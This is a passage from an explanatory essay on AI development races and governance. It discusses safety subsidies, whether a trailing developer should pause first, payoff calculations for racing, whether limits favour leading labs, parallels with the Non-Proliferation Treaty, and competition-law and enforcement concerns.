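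Subsidising safety alone is also difficult, because a developer can use the same chips to improve performance. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer usually helps, while subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often does harm. A government could instead require safety work. But in Gan's simulation, when every lab's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent of compute, racing labs raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves less compute for customers. The chance of disaster falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limits speed.

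### Asking the follower to pause first

The online essay *Pause from behind losing heroically* argues that in some races the follower should stop, although people usually expect the leader to slow down first. If the follower is going to lose anyway, stopping gives the leader time to make its system safe.

Suppose two developers progress at the same speed and the follower is nine months behind. If the leader pauses alone for more than nine months, the follower will overtake it. If the follower has stopped, the leader can pause for 18 months and keep its whole lead. The follower doesn't have to be sure that the leader will pause in response. A 20 percent chance of a pause that would cut the risk of disaster by ten percentage points reduces that risk by two points on average.

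The argument holds only if the follower has no chance of winning at current speeds, the leader will not slow down enough on its own to be overtaken, the follower would rather live under a victorious leader than risk a disaster, and there is no second prize worth racing for. The leader must also be able to see if the follower starts again, and be sure of staying ahead if both resume, even if someone finds a new technical approach during the pause.

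The most serious objection is that a follower with any chance of winning may do the reverse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race or pause. In one outcome, called "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears a disaster and expects to win anyway, while the follower races because the leader's caution gives it an opening.

A simplified calculation using their assumed 15 percent risk from racing shows how strong that temptation can be. Suppose winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −*C*, and the follower's system can cause a disaster only if it wins. Against a paused leader, a follower with a chance *p* of winning expects *p*(0.85 − 0.15*C*) from racing, which is positive whenever *C* is below about 5.7, however small *p* is. For example, a follower that considered a disaster five times as bad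 as winning is good would still race with only a 1 percent chance of winning.

Sharing the prize could make a follower more willing to stop. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the follower would race only if *C* were below about 3.7. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a smaller advantage for the winner leaves more room for a mutual pause.

Pausing from behind suits cases where the gap is wide and both sides expect it to last. If only the frontier matters, the follower's pause protects none of the margin unless the leader responds. The follower must also convince the leader that it has really stopped. In the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, one contributor argues that a halt by a single company or country is not credible without assurances. The original proposer mostly abandoned the idea in May 2026, doubting that AI progress would be smooth enough for the scenario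 or that a short pause would allow enough time to make AI safe.

### Whether limits protect the leaders

Critics of limits on AI development suspect that they protect the companies and countries already in front. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in 1968, drew the same complaint because it allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons for the time being while forbidding everyone else to acquire them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty with a similar imbalance. Only the United States and China would sit on its executive council at first, although other powerful states could join later.

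How much a limit protects the leader depends on what it restricts. For example, a leader might have a capability of 10 and three million chips, while a follower has a capability of 6 and one million chips.

| Limit | Effect on the leader | Effect on the follower |
|---|---|---|
| No system above 10 | Must stop | Can catch up |
| The same small share of compute for capability research | Slows, but remains faster than the follower | Slows |
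| The same fixed cost for audits and licences | Bears a small cost relative to its size | Bears a larger cost relative to its size |

The criticism is fair for equal research shares and fixed costs, which can preserve or widen a lead. It does not apply to an equal cap on chips, which takes most from the largest developer, or to a ceiling on capability, which restrains only the leader until the follower reaches it. If danger depends only on the most capable system, a ceiling protects the shared margin as much as stopping both developers would. But if every system above the safety threshold adds danger, the follower's progress under the ceiling can add to it. The leader also has the most reason to oppose a ceiling.

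Leading AI developers could also compensate followers with technology or a share of the profits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a precedent. States without nuclear weapons objected to its first drafts, and the nuclear powers added promises to share peaceful nuclear technology. These promises gave the other states a reason to join, even though the two groups remained unequal.

Companies that agree on a limit among themselves are also subject to competition law. Gan suggests separating rules on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, which companies usually use to exploit customers. Even a rule about research alone would delay better products, and the simulation doesn't include the prices or customer demand needed to work out whether customers would gain overall.

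*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that enforcing a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Neither compensation nor a carefully chosen limit fully answers this argument, because it concerns the enforcer's power, which could be dangerous even if every developer were the same size. Letting leaders and followers inspect each other would put some check on that power. But inspectors who could see enough to catch a violation might also learn enough to help their own side catch up.
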